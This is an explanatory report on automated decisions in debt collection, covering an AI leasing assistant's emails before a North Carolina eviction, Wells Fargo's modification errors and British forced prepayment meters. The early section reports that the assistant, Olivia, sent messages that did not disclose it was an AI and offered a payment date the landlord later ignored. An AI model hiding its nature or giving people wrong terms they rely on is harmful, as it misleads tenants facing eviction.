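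The emails should then have reached whoever arranged the lockout. State senator Jim Burgin told WRAL that someone should have reviewed the documents before evicting Mack. Reviewing them is harder when conversations and accounts are in different programs. EliseAI can copy notes of its conversations into the widely used accounting programs Entrata and RealPage, but not into Yardi, which it also works with. An employee preparing an eviction from a Yardi ledger could miss a promise the assistant made the week before.

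Mack also says she had recently had surgery. According to HeadTopics, a news aggregator, she warned Olivia that her recovery would delay the rent. UKNIP reports only that she warned the management company. If she did tell Olivia, that was a clear reason to refer her case to a person. But HeadTopics also reports that she had discussed her condition in person with an agent at the office. If so, a person knew about the surgery and the eviction still went ahead. Referral helps only if the case reaches someone who can stop the lockout, and the agent may not have had that power.

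Landymore reports that Olivia's messages normally identify it as an AI, but the ones Mack received did not. According to Kosior, EliseAI's assistant also used a human name in 2024 and identified itself as a virtual assistant only if the tenant asked. Kosior took tenants' failure to notice as a sign of how good the technology was. Eric Dunn, litigation director of the National Housing Law Project, called it an "unfair and deceptive practice". He wants landlords to ask tenants first whether they want to discuss their rent with a chatbot.

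Burgin has tried for three years to pass a "Bot Bill" that would require companies to disclose when people are communicating with AI. Disclosure might have prompted Mack to check with the office, but it would not have corrected the date. It could also have made her position worse if the landlord argued that she should have known not to trust a machine. Burgin, too, distinguished between notification and liability.

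### Whether the landlord had to honour the date

Apparent authority is the legal rule that binds an organisation to what someone does in its name if the organisation's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe that the person had the power to do it. If a letting agent waives a late fee against a private instruction from head office, the landlord may have to accept the waiver, because the tenant could not have known about the instruction. Colony told residents that Olivia could handle rent questions, and the emails carried the complex's name, so Mack had good reason to think that whoever wrote them could agree a date.

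The rule developed for human agents, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. This helps a tenant in Mack's position. If Olivia was only a tool, its emails were the landlord's own, like a form letter with the wrong date, and the landlord can't easily disown them by saying the software exceeded its authority.

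*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, dealt with a similar defence. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to the correct policy.

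Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether from a static page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

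The tribunal decided the case as negligent misrepresentation, carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on and suffer a loss from, so Moffatt did not have to prove that the chatbot had made a contract. That matters for Mack because American courts generally do not enforce a creditor's bare promise to wait for money already due, since the debtor gives nothing new in return. She would do better to argue that she relied on the email. Without it, she might have used the days between 8 and 16 November to go to court sooner, look for emergency help with the rent or find somewhere else to live.

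The decision is not binding in North Carolina, as *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934* (DRMahfouz, 2026) notes. Mack's reliance is also easier to challenge than Moffatt's. Moffatt was buying a ticket and had no reason to suspect a mistake, whereas Leach says Mack already knew about the pending eviction. A court could decide that a tenant who knows of a judgment should ask whether a new payment date affects it. Mack could reply that in her experience it did, because paying had let her stay before.

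The judgment also limits what the email could do, because an email between landlord and tenant can't amend it. Eviction for unpaid rent in North Carolina takes two steps, according to UNC School of Government's *After the Storm*. A landlord first wins a judgment for possession of the home, then applies to the clerk of court for a writ that authorises the sheriff to remove the tenant. The second step happens only if the landlord asks for it, so Colony could have waited until 30 November. Leach's description of the lockout as "court-ordered" is accurate but leaves out the landlord's part in it.

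Reports of the case do not establish when Colony applied for the writ. If it applied after 8 November, someone requested the lockout when the emails were already in the complex's records. If it applied earlier, the application had already made the date Olivia offered meaningless, but an employee could still have warned Mack on Monday 9 November. By Leach's account, a clear warning came on the 18th, a day before the lockout.

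The court's refusal on 19 November does not settle any of this, because the reports give no reasons for it. Even if the lockout was lawful, Mack might still claim compensation for what she lost by relying on the email, such as the cost of a hotel. Moffatt similarly won money, not a change to Air Canada's fare policy. Landymore reports that Mack was still trying to reverse the eviction in court as of 23 November.

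### The claim that software removes bias

EliseAI argues that tenants get fairer treatment when managers no longer handle these conversations. Kosior told Bisnow that tenants used to call in with "sob stories" about why they couldn't pay, which brought human bias into the discussion. With AI, he said, "we're able to remove that bias entirely". The assistant has no friendships with tenants and doesn't get angry at them. Tenants who might struggle to make their case in English in person can also discuss a bill with it at midnight, in any of 47 languages by Walsh's count.

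Dunn, who objects to undisclosed chatbots, accepts part of this argument. Dunn told Bisnow that property managers can be hostile to tenants who are behind on rent and can play favourites, and that a machine presumably would not. Discretion has harmed people in other settings too, including the Dutch student grants office.

But some sob stories are true, and some justify changing the decision. A manager who never hears them can't favor a friend, but can't make a justified exception either. EliseAI also doesn't treat all tenants alike, because its tone depends on their payment history. A tenant whose wages always arrive on the 5th will look like a persistent late payer and get the sharper messages.

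EliseAI handles the conversation, but the manager still answers the eviction prompt, so the software also leaves the manager's bias in place at the most serious step. A hostile manager can press "yes" for one tenant and "no" for another with the same debt, and a fair manager may now know less about both. Kosior gave Bisnow collection figures, but none comparing how managers and software treated similar tenants. Comparing extensions and eviction filings by race, disability and language, before and after a landlord adopted the software, would test the claim directly.

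Research on what the public wants does not fully support either side. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, surveyed 777 people in the United States between April and August 2025. They randomly assigned each participant to a scenario about a medical insurance premium, a job application, a prison sentence or a mortgage rate. In each scenario, one company made the decision and another supplied software that estimated a risk, such as the chance that a borrower would default. Participants rated how acceptable human and automated decisions would be and explained their answers in their own words.

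In three of the four scenarios, participants significantly preferred a human decision. They valued people's judgement, understanding of context and ability to consider things that numbers don't capture. They also credited software with efficiency and apparent objectivity in structured tasks, and worried about bias in both people and machines. Their answers are consistent with having software calculate the arrears and a person decide whether a tenant's circumstances justify more time.

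Bosri and colleagues also made participants choose between imperfect systems. In the hiring scenario, one option strongly favoured brunettes but was otherwise correct, while another favoured nobody but gave highly incorrect results. Preferences depended heavily on the setting. Participants' idea of fairness was broader than the formal definitions, and they tended to regard unfair outcomes as inaccurate. Kosior's idea of fairness, in which removing the manager's feelings removes bias, is closer to a formal definition. By the participants' standard, a system with no information about why the rent is late could treat tenants consistently and still be wrong.

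None of the scenarios involved rent or eviction. The mortgage scenario comes closest, but it concerns the price of a new loan, not whether someone loses their home. The study had about 194 people in each scenario, which is enough to detect a general preference for human judgement, though many tenants may still have dealt with a bad manager. It measured what people find acceptable and did not test whether human decisions are fairer.

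Landlords could address favouritism and still allow exceptions. The assistant could tell every tenant who is late with rent about the same options, so that help doesn't depend on who thinks to ask. Staff could decide unusual cases and record why they grant or refuse each extension, so that the landlord can check whether some groups of tenants are treated worse.

### A campaign in Philadelphia

WHYY's *Philly tenants are fighting to limit AI in property management. Here’s why* describes a campaign by the local chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America to restrict such software by law. The chapter is working with City Council members on draft legislation, and wants to stop property managers using AI to handle repair requests or calculate arrears. Campaigners say AI calculations have led to false accusations of late payment and to late fees, though their evidence so far is anecdotal.

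The two demands are connected because repairs can affect how much rent a tenant owes. In Pennsylvania, if a landlord fails to keep a home safe and habitable, the tenant may withhold rent, or pay for the repair and deduct the cost. An accounting program with no record of the repair problem will show the unpaid rent as ordinary arrears. Vincent Montoya, an organiser, wants landlords to store each repair request exactly as the tenant wrote it, so the tenant can show it to a judge. If an assistant summarises a complaint about mice as a request for cleaning, it could weaken the tenant's defence against an eviction months later.

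A ban on using AI to calculate arrears might achieve less than its supporters hope. Ordinary accounting software will also produce a false debt if a payment goes to the wrong account, as in Greensboro. A duty to check disputed balances before charging a fee or sending a notice would cover such errors whatever their cause.

Property managers answer that they are not replacing people. Kelli Tomczak, a vice-president at the HOW Group, which operates 25 apartment buildings in the city, told WHYY that its AI sends reminders to late payers and starts other tasks that staff usually finish. Steven Chintaman of the Pennsylvania Apartment Association said that automation lets employees focus on work that needs human judgement, including tenants' complaints and disputes. Brookfield made a similar point to Bisnow, adding that staff dislike chasing rent and that good employees are hard to hire.

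The benefit to tenants depends on what landlords do with the time the software saves. Larice Hill, who rents at Kings Ferry Square Apartments in South Philadelphia, told WHYY that since her building began using AI software, "Nobody calls you back." She says she can get an answer only by going to the office during its new opening hours. After months of waiting for the manager to deal with mice, she paid for an exterminator herself.

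## Wells Fargo's mortgage software and the foreclosures that followed

Between 2010 and 2018, software at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, refused some borrowers easier mortgage terms because it miscalculated whether they qualified. The error led to wrong outcomes on about 3,200 accounts, and the bank foreclosed on more than 1,200 of the homes involved. Unlike the student in Greensboro, these borrowers could not produce receipts showing that they owed nothing, because they were behind on their payments.

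The help was a loan modification, a change to the terms of a mortgage that makes it easier to repay. In 2009 the US Treasury started the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) to reduce foreclosures after the financial crisis. It paid companies that manage mortgages $1,000 for each permanent modification, and in return they had to follow its rules. Wells Fargo applied these rules with an underwriting tool, software that uses a borrower's figures to determine whether they qualify. It also used the tool for other relief programmes, including those of the Federal Housing Administration.

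### An overstated legal fee

For borrowers already in foreclosure, the calculation included the bank's legal fees, up to a maximum. In *Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Approval of Proposed Class Action Settlement* (Schrag, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2020), the borrowers' lawyers say the software added this maximum to the fees the bank had incurred, instead of treating it as a limit.

Suppose the bank's lawyers had billed $1,500 and the maximum was $2,000. The software would have used $3,500 instead of the correct $1,500. A borrower who easily qualified would still have qualified despite the extra $2,000, but one close to the limit could have failed. That would explain why the error changed the result for only some borrowers.

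Wells Fargo said it never charged anyone the inflated fees. The software used them only in its calculation, so borrowers had no incorrect bill to dispute. To challenge a denial, they would have had to know what fee the software had used, what the maximum was and how the software had combined the two.

### Nearly five years from discovery to disclosure

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gives the fullest official chronology in its *Consent Order* (2022), which Wells Fargo agreed to without admitting or denying the findings. According to the CFPB, the bank learned of the calculation problem in late 2013, reviewed it and concluded that it did not affect borrowers' chances of getting a loan modification, but tried to correct it anyway. In March 2018, the bank found that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer modifications to some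 borrowers.

Schrag and colleagues say a partial fix came in 2015 but a related error continued until 2018. According to *Litigation Developments*, a digest from the law firm WBK, the bank detected the error twice before fully fixing it.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Supplemental Class Action Settlement* (2022) describes how regulators examined the bank's mortgage business for much of this time. In 2011 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found unsound practices in Wells Fargo's foreclosures, and the bank agreed to a plan to ensure that it followed the HAMP rules. In 2015 the OCC found that the bank had not met its obligations and barred it from expanding its mortgage servicing business.

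The OCC found a separate software error. From March 2013 to October 2014, one of the bank's loan decision tools miscalculated escrow, the money a lender collects to pay a borrower's property taxes and insurance, on 76,720 accounts. As a result, the bank wrongly denied about 184 loan modifications. In May 2016 the bank agreed to pay a $70 million penalty and the OCC ended its order. The error in the legal fees continued for almost two more years.

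Wells Fargo first disclosed the error publicly in August 2018, in a quarterly report to investors. Fortune's *Wells Fargo May Have Accidentally Foreclosed 400 Homes* (2018) puts the bank's initial count at about 625 customers wrongly refused loan modifications, of whom about 400 lost their homes. The bank had set aside $8 million for them, according to American Banker's *Wells Fargo sets aside $8M to cover loan-mod mistakes*. In November, a second filing raised the count to 870 denials and about 545 foreclosures, as Fortune (2018) reported. The filing also extended the period of the error to 15 March 2010 through 30 April 2018.

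Those numbers were still far too low. A class action for borrowers whose homes the bank had sold in foreclosure covered 505 people when the court approved a settlement in October 2020. Shortly afterwards the bank identified another 741, bringing the total to 1,246. A second class action, for borrowers whose homes the bank had not sold in foreclosure, covered about 1,830 more, according to *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2021). Together the two cases cover about 3,076 borrowers, close to the CFPB's figure of about 3,200 accounts.

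Some of the affected borrowers waited years for an explanation. Viola Thomas lost her home in February 2012 through a short sale, in which the owner sells for less than the mortgage debt. The bank's letter of apology was dated 17 June 2019.

IEEE Spectrum's *Wells Fargo Quietly Reveals "Calculation Error" That Affected Customers' Mortgage Loans* (2018) reported the bank's position that there was no clear "cause and effect" between the error and the foreclosures. The bank has a point about individual cases, since some borrowers would have fallen behind again after a modification, and a correct calculation would not have prevented all 1,246 foreclosures. But all of these borrowers lost a chance the rules entitled them to, and the bank can't now tell which of them would have kept up the payments.

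### What a reviewer would have needed

An employee who had to approve every denial before it took effect would see a borrower in arrears, a foreclosure under way, a legal fee of $3,500 and a result of "does not qualify". All of this would look normal. Even a conscientious and sympathetic employee could sign, because the denial would appear to follow from the programme's rules.

To notice the error, the employee would have needed the lawyers' invoice, the programme's maximum, and a reason to compare them with the figure in the calculation. Running the case through the tool again would have produced the same answer. To act on the error, the employee would have needed the authority to overrule the tool and a way to report that the fault might affect other borrowers. People checking a computer's output also miss visible errors, but in this case the usual paperwork might not have shown the error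 at all.

People at Wells Fargo examined the formula in 2013 and knew it was wrong, but they mistakenly concluded that the error was harmless. The CFPB does not explain how they reached that conclusion. If they tested a few accounts where the borrower qualified or failed by a wide margin, using the correct fee would not have changed the results, and the error would have seemed harmless. A safer test would have been to recalculate every past denial with the correct fee and count the results that changed.

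A correction might have helped Alicia Hernandez, who defaulted on the mortgage on her New Jersey condominium in about 2012 or 2013. The bank refused her a trial modification and foreclosed in 2015, at least a year after its staff had learned of the error. If the refusal came before late 2013, recalculating old denials could have uncovered the mistake while she still had her home. If it came later, the bank would have offered her the modification had it corrected the tool.

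### Checking the calculation itself

An auditor can discover that a tool is wrong without examining every file. If a share *p* of denials is wrong, a random sample of *n* denials will include at least one wrong denial with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If one denial in 100 is wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 40 per cent chance of including one, and a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance. The auditor has to recalculate each sampled case independently of the bank's software, using the original documents and the programme's published rules.

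Checking the figures that go into the decision is quicker. If the software added the maximum fee to the actual fee, as the borrowers' lawyers say, the total exceeded the maximum whenever the bank had incurred any fee. A single automatic check for fees above the maximum would have caught all of those accounts, including those where the error did not change the result. The check would have had to take the maximum from the programme's own rules, because the related errors that lasted until 2018 concerned the maximum fees themselves.

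Auditors also have to decide how many errors to tolerate. A limit of 5 per cent may be reasonable for clerical slips, which happen one at a time. But under that limit, a tool that wrongly refuses one applicant in 100 would pass, even though its faulty formula will keep refusing people until someone changes it. If recalculation shows that the formula caused even one wrong denial, that is reason enough to investigate every denial.

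Separate recalculation has found errors at Wells Fargo that earlier checks missed. Under a national settlement over foreclosure practices, the bank received credit for relief it gave to borrowers, and an internal review group checked the amounts. *Wells Scorecard* (2013), a report on the bank's compliance, lists several mistakes in this work. In one, the internal group approved credit for modified loans based on the wrong loan balance, and the settlement's monitor and an outside firm found the mistake. The error was only $3,515, and the internal group caught some larger errors itself.

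Wells Fargo owed debtors larger sums in credits and refunds under another settlement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an independent reviewer found that the bank had calculated some payments with a formula that gave people too little, and made it pay another $658,344. More than $10 million of the $78.7 million the bank paid to eligible debtors was a direct result of the reviewer's work. In both examples a faulty calculation produced a plausible figure, though neither involved denials of relief.

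A sample of denials would miss borrowers about whom the bank never made a decision. The CFPB also found that from July 2013 to September 2018, Wells Fargo wrongly recorded about 190 borrowers as dead and therefore never assessed them for a type of modification that required no application. To find such cases, the audit would also have to cover borrowers in arrears whom the software had skipped.

A sample can reveal that a formula is wrong, but the bank has to recalculate every case to find everyone the error harmed. If the bank has kept the data, one wrong formula is easier to correct across all past cases than the varied mistakes of a hundred underwriters working by hand, which would have no common fault to trace. Even so, Wells Fargo was still finding affected borrowers more than two years after its first public count.

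Reviewing individual cases would still have been useful just before a foreclosure sale. Far fewer borrowers reach that stage than apply for help, so the bank could have had someone recalculate each borrower's eligibility from the documents and consider any hardship the formula left out. That stage is also the last chance to correct an error in time to save the home.

### What the borrowers received

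The bank's letters of apology came with payments, usually between $5,000 and $15,000. Hernandez received about $15,000 in 2018 and sued that December on behalf of borrowers across the country.

In June 2019 the judge rejected the borrowers' contract claim, because the mortgage contracts gave the bank the right to foreclose on a borrower in default and did not mention modifications. The bank's duty to offer modifications came from government programmes. The borrowers revived the claim with evidence that the bank had treated a modification as a way to cure a default, but they settled before the court ruled on whether that was enough.

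Borrowers could also have struggled to sue individually. In the court's *Order re Motion for Class Certification* (2020), the judge noted that many could not afford to gather the evidence and hire the experts the case required. In the same order, the judge refused to let them pursue emotional distress claims as a group, because whether the bank's conduct was outrageous would depend on each borrower's circumstances.

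Wells Fargo paid $18.5 million to settle with the first 505 people and agreed to pay $21.9 million for the 741 it found later. The formula for financial losses used each loan's unpaid balance as a rough measure of the lost modification's value, with reductions for long periods of arrears. In the second group, these payments ranged from $14,000 to $116,502. A further $1.45 million went to 104 people who claimed severe emotional distress, in awards of $11,400 to $34,420.

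In the other class action, the bank agreed to a $12 million settlement that based payments on what happened to each borrower after the denial. Borrowers who lost their homes in short sales would get $19,000 each. Those whose loans moved to another company, which then foreclosed, would get $13,000. Those who eventually received a modification from Wells Fargo would get $1,000.

These settlements paid borrowers money but did not return their homes. An expert for the borrowers put the first group's losses at up to $50 million, including the value of their homes above the debt they would have owed after a modification and the extra cost of renting somewhere similar. The $18.5 million settlement was 37 per cent of that estimate, and $4.5 million of the settlement went to the borrowers' lawyers. The bank argued that only the lost home value counted, which would have limited the claim to $22.9 million.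 Neither estimate covered the distress of losing a home.

The money came too late for some borrowers. Letters to 52 of the 741 borrowers in the second group came back undelivered. At least 21 of those 52 had apparently died, and nobody had found their next of kin.

### The 2022 order and its end

In December 2022 the CFPB announced that Wells Fargo would pay $3.7 billion. Most of the compensation was for car loans and deposit accounts, according to CFPB figures. Mortgage customers were due at least $195 million, of which about $77.2 million was for the error in legal fees. That $77.2 million is nearly ten times what the bank first set aside, and averages roughly $24,000 for each of the 3,200 accounts. It is unclear whether it includes the class settlements, so the amounts can't simply be added together. Another $2.4 million was for the borrowers the bank had recorded as dead.

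The remaining $1.7 billion was a penalty, which the CFPB did not divide between mortgages and the bank's other violations. The order set specific rules for refunds on car loans, frozen accounts and overdraft fees. For the modification errors, it required the bank only to "address the issue that resulted in harm" where necessary. It did not require Wells Fargo to recalculate denials regularly or have a person review them before a foreclosure.

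The bank announced on 28 January 2025 that this order had been terminated, almost a year before its three-year limit (Wells Fargo, 2025). The OCC had issued a separate order in September 2021 over the bank's handling of alternatives to foreclosure (Wells Fargo, 2021). It ended that order in March 2025, according to Fidelity's *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order*.

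## Forced prepayment meters and remote disconnection in energy supply

Recalculation could have exposed Wells Fargo's mistake because the bank's own papers contained the correct legal fee. Energy suppliers, by contrast, may have no record of what should stop them cutting off a household, such as an oxygen machine in the home.

In Great Britain, a supplier must take all reasonable steps to recover a debt through a prepayment meter before it disconnects a household. Many people choose these meters, but a supplier can also impose one on a customer in arrears.

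### From an unpaid bill to an empty meter

Suppose a household owes £300 for electricity. The supplier's software sends reminders and logs each unanswered letter, email and call. After enough of these, it marks contact as failed, and the household becomes a candidate for forced prepayment.

If the home has an older meter, the supplier needs a court warrant to enter and replace it. It must give seven working days' notice for electricity and seven days for gas, and a magistrate should check the warrant before approving it, according to Which?'s *Can your energy company force you to have a prepayment meter?* The supplier can usually add up to £150 in warrant costs to the debt. It can switch a smart meter to prepayment remotely without a warrant.

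From then on the household pays in advance, and the supplier can take part of each top-up towards the old debt. If the customer adds £20 and the supplier takes £8, that leaves £12 for heat and light. When the credit runs out, the supply stops. Ofgem, the energy regulator, calls this self-disconnection, but the customer may have had no money left to add. Nobody at the supplier checks then whether the household can safely go without power, so a person has to check before the supplier switches the household to prepayment.

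### What silence tells a supplier

A customer who does not reply to any letters may be refusing to pay. But they may also be in hospital, unable to read English or too depressed to open the post, or they may see little reason to reply because they have no money.

A supplier would need to know that households that can pay ignore it far more often than those that can't before treating silence as evidence of ability to pay. Suppose that 70 of every 100 households in arrears can't afford to pay and 30 can. If four in ten of each group ignore the supplier, 28 of the 40 silent households can't pay, which is the same 70 per cent as among all households in arrears. Even if households that can pay are twice as likely to stay silent, at six in ten against three in ten, more than half of the silent households (21 of 39) can't pay.

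Some suppliers nevertheless treated unresponsive customers more harshly. Ofgem's *Market compliance review* (2026) describes companies that set unaffordable default repayment rates when a customer was absent during a forced installation, or when they could not reach the customer before a remote switch. Customers could agree a lower rate if they got in touch, but those who couldn't get in touch kept the high rate, which made them more likely to run out of credit.

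### Warrants by the hundred

Energy prices rose sharply in 2022, and Ofgem's *Extending protections on prepayment meters installed under warrant* (2025) records that suppliers forced more customers with unpaid bills onto prepayment meters that year. Magistrates in England and Wales were approving the warrants to install these meters in bulk. The i newspaper reported that one court in northern England had approved 496 in just under four minutes.

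The magistrates were humans in the loop, since no agent could lawfully enter a home without their approval, but nobody can review a case in half a second. Lawyers who sign debt claims in large batches also have too little time to review each one. More time would have helped only if the magistrates had also seen the supplier's notes on the household and those notes were complete.

In early 2023 The Times reported that debt agents working for British Gas were fitting prepayment meters in vulnerable customers' homes, according to Reuters' *British Gas owner to pay $27 million after prepay meter probe* (2026). Gaydio, a radio broadcaster, reported that agents had broken into some of the homes. British Gas suspended the work in early February. The other suppliers also agreed to stop forced installations and remote switches to prepayment while Ofgem rewrote the rules. Courts in England and Wales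 stopped listing warrant applications, though Ofgem understood that Scottish courts were still listing them.

### What auditors found at British Gas

Ofgem's *Decision to close investigation into British Gas prepayment meter practices* (2026) covers the five years before the suspension. In that time, British Gas switched a meter remotely or pursued a warrant in 202,617 cases, including cases where it never carried out the warrant. PwC, an accountancy firm, audited a random sample of 383 cases.

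In 40 of the sampled cases, or 10.4 per cent, the customer was moved to prepayment or left on it when this was not "safe and reasonably practicable", the test in suppliers' licences. Ofgem thought it reasonable to extrapolate from the sample. Applying that rate to all the cases gives about 21,000 such cases, with a range of roughly 15,000 to 28,000 after allowing for sampling error.

In 32 of the sampled cases, British Gas could not show that it had adequately tried to find out whether the customer was vulnerable. Better questions might have helped in these cases. In 23 of the sampled cases, it pursued a warrant without an adequate risk assessment even though the account carried a risk marker. Software could have used that marker to block the warrant until someone had assessed the risk.

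Some customers in PwC's sample had asked for a payment plan or volunteered to have a prepayment meter, but British Gas continued to pursue them with a warrant. Ofgem found breaches of its rules on fair treatment in almost a fifth of the accounts.

Like Wells Fargo, British Gas had early warnings. An external review in 2018 and an internal audit in 2021 identified some of the failings, including persistent poor performance by an offshore contractor. British Gas took some action, but Ofgem judged it inadequate and said the improvements did not last.

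British Gas also did too little to help customers after switching them to prepayment. Smart meters can show in detail when a household loses supply, but the company monitored them the same way as older meters. It left out some customers who had recently been in contact and intervened no more than four times a year.

British Gas staff could give vulnerable customers extra credit to keep the power on, but only up to default limits on the amount and frequency. They could refer a case to someone who might allow more, but the guidance on when and how to do this was unclear. In 2023 the company replaced these referrals with a process that required customers who still owed money for earlier extra credit to share their bank data, and it normally turned down those who refused. Ofgem found that this process also broke the rules.

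The case ended in May 2026 with a settlement. Ofgem announced that British Gas had agreed to pay £20 million into a fund that Ofgem oversees, compensate customers affected between 2018 and 2021, and write off up to £70 million of vulnerable customers' debt. British Gas's parent company, Centrica, did not expect the settlement to affect its financial guidance for the year, according to DirectorsTalk's *Ofgem closes British Gas prepayment meter investigation*.

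### The other suppliers

Ofgem's review of the other suppliers, which ended in June 2026, found 1,925 wrongful prepayment meters among more than 150,000 accounts, a little over 1 per cent. An interim estimate a year earlier was below 1 per cent, according to Credit Connect's *Energy suppliers commit £18.6m to compensation and debt write off*.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, although British Gas's rate looks about eight times as high. PwC independently audited a random sample from five years at British Gas. The other suppliers had to reassess their own customers after independent audits of their procedures, and a company may judge its own past decisions more leniently. Their review also covered a shorter period.

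Ofgem found that most of the 1,925 cases resulted from human error or poor quality checks, such as agents not following their company's procedures. Some suppliers also did not automatically exclude customers whose records said they depended on a power supply for medical reasons. Other checks usually identified these customers before the switch. But when a fact already on record always rules out a switch, software can apply the rule more reliably than an agent who has to remember it.

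Ofgem's guidelines set compensation at £1,000 where a supplier had wrongly installed a prepayment meter and £500 where it had failed to consider a customer's vulnerability. Suppliers paid about £7 million to 46,027 customers, two-thirds of whom received small sums for faults in procedures or record-keeping. They also wrote off £13 million of debt and provided £55 million in hardship payments and other debt relief.

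Ofgem dealt with OVO Energy separately because OVO had failed to monitor existing prepayment customers properly, including some it knew to be vulnerable (Scottish Housing News, *OVO agrees settlement in prepayment meter monitoring investigation*). OVO agreed to pay £7 million into the fund and give high-risk and vulnerable customers £3.4 million in credit or debt relief (Ofgem, *OVO Energy*).

### Households a supplier may not switch

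The new rules took effect in November 2023 and cover remote switches as well as warrants. Ofgem's *PPM Guidance (Safe and Reasonably Practicable)* (2023) lists households that suppliers must never move to prepayment without consent, and others that they must assess further.

| | Never move without consent | Assess further |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A child under 2, or someone aged 75 or over with no support in the home | A child aged 5 or under |
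| Physical health | Dependence on powered medical equipment, a health alarm or a warm home; severe, chronic or terminal illness | Other serious conditions, such as Parkinson's disease or multiple sclerosis |
| Mental health and development | | Serious conditions, such as clinical depression, dementia or learning disabilities |
| Temporary circumstances | | Pregnancy, bereavement and similar situations |
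| Use of the meter | Nobody in the home can reach, operate or top up the meter | |

The first column is a set of stop rules. The second requires the supplier to judge whether the household can afford the energy it needs. If the household is likely to lose supply often or for long periods, and to suffer significant harm as a result, the supplier must not go ahead.

Ofgem's original proposal set the age protection at people aged 85 or over and did not absolutely bar forced installation in homes with young children. Some suppliers objected to any age limit, arguing that age alone is a poor guide to whether a person can manage a prepayment meter, or that most people over 85 would already qualify on other grounds. Ofgem replied in *Involuntary Prepayment Meter (PPM)* (2023) that older people are more likely to have serious illnesses and less likely to be able to get help online. An age limit is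 crude, but a supplier with a date of birth on file can apply it without asking anyone to disclose an illness.

Before it forces any household onto prepayment, the supplier must meet several further conditions:

- The customer must owe at least £200 for that fuel, the debt must have been outstanding for at least three months, and there must be no repayment plan.
- The supplier must try to contact the customer at least ten times through several channels.
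- Trained staff must visit the home at least once, with an audio recorder or body camera.
- Someone independent of the debt recovery and installation teams must assess the case.
- A welfare officer or another senior person must be present or available by phone during visits to decide borderline cases.

Under these rules, suppliers must again visit homes with smart meters, even though they can switch the meters remotely. They also can't tie staff incentives to the number of meters installed, so the assessor gets no bonus for approving an installation.

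After the switch, the supplier must provide £30 of repayable credit on each meter. It must try to contact the customer at least three times in the first fortnight, starting within three days, and check that they can use the meter. It must watch for self-disconnection, offer support when it happens and reassess at least once a year whether prepayment is still suitable. If the switch broke the rules, the supplier must offer to reverse it and pay compensation that reflects any harm.

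Under the rules, suppliers should assume that anyone facing forced prepayment is probably in financial difficulty. This is a better way to treat customers who don't respond than applying the old default repayment rates. But if nobody answers the ten messages or the door, the supplier may still switch the household to prepayment after making reasonable attempts to assess it from other information. According to the guidance, some of these switches will be wrong, and suppliers may have to reverse them.

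A complete ban on switching unresponsive households to prepayment would prevent those mistakes, but it would also let anyone avoid prepayment by not answering. How many of these cases a person should review depends partly on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A supplier could reduce the harm from its mistakes by collecting nothing towards the old debt until it has spoken to the customer.

### Registers and the people they miss

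Suppliers record customers who need extra help on a Priority Services Register. It covers people over pension age, people with a disability or long-term illness, and others in vulnerable situations. Suppliers must take reasonable steps to identify these customers. They share the customers' basic details with certain other organisations through industry systems. Suppliers must check the register before forcing a household onto prepayment.

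A register can miss people who have never heard of it, don't want to tell an energy company about an illness, or became ill last week. It can also miss someone other than the account holder, such as a partner on dialysis. Some customers tell their supplier and still don't appear because staff fail to record this, as Ofgem found at some companies.

If an account can only have a marker or no marker, software may treat a customer who was never asked about illness the same as one who said that nobody in the home is ill. A separate "not known" entry would let the software hold the accounts of customers who haven't been asked until someone has checked. Ofgem also requires suppliers to accept relevant information from customers' representatives and from organisations such as Citizens Advice, which may know about an illness that the customer has never mentioned to the supplier.

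### The death of Linda Daniels

Linda Daniels, 68, had congestive heart failure and was in hospice care at her home in Newark, New Jersey, where she depended on electrically powered oxygen. On 5 July 2018, during a heatwave, the utility PSE&G cut off her power because of an overdue bill, and she died that afternoon.

Fortune (2018) reported the company's claim that it had tried to contact the household at least 15 times and visited twice before the disconnection. Ofgem now requires fewer attempts than that, so its minimum would not have protected her. Her family had paid $500 two days before the disconnection. KFF Health News' *State Highlights* noted that her medical equipment ran around the clock and had added to the bill, so the illness that made a disconnection dangerous had also helped to put her in arrears.

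PSE&G hired the attorney Ted Wells to investigate. According to New Jersey 101.5's *Power was cut, and a woman died. PSEG screwed up, report says*, he found that PSE&G's records did not mention the oxygen or the hospice care, and he concluded that the company had not acted improperly in disconnecting the power. The family says that Daniels had met company representatives in person a month earlier and that they had promised to update her account. If so, the company learned of her medical needs before it cut the power but did not record them.

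PSE&G cut off the home's power at about 9.45 am. It usually disconnects homes at the meter, but this time it cut the supply at the pole because there was a pit bull in the yard. The family phoned repeatedly, and a call centre employee correctly decided that the company should restore the power. But the employee did not notice the pole disconnection in the record, so the first worker assigned to the job could not reconnect the home at the meter.

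Some staff who took the later calls referred them to senior colleagues, but none of those colleagues spoke to a dispatcher to make sure the job had priority. One had a subordinate email them a reminder to do so, but forgot even after receiving it. Daniels died at about 4.24 pm, more than six and a half hours after the disconnection. When a crew came that night, a relative swore at the senior worker for being late. The worker felt unsafe and left without reconnecting the power, which came back the next morning.

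Wells found that the company's rules for referring urgent cases either did not fit the situation or did not exist. The family reached people who understood the danger, but those people couldn't restore the power themselves or didn't follow the request through. A smart meter might have helped, because an employee with the authority to use it could have restored the supply remotely while the family was still on the phone.

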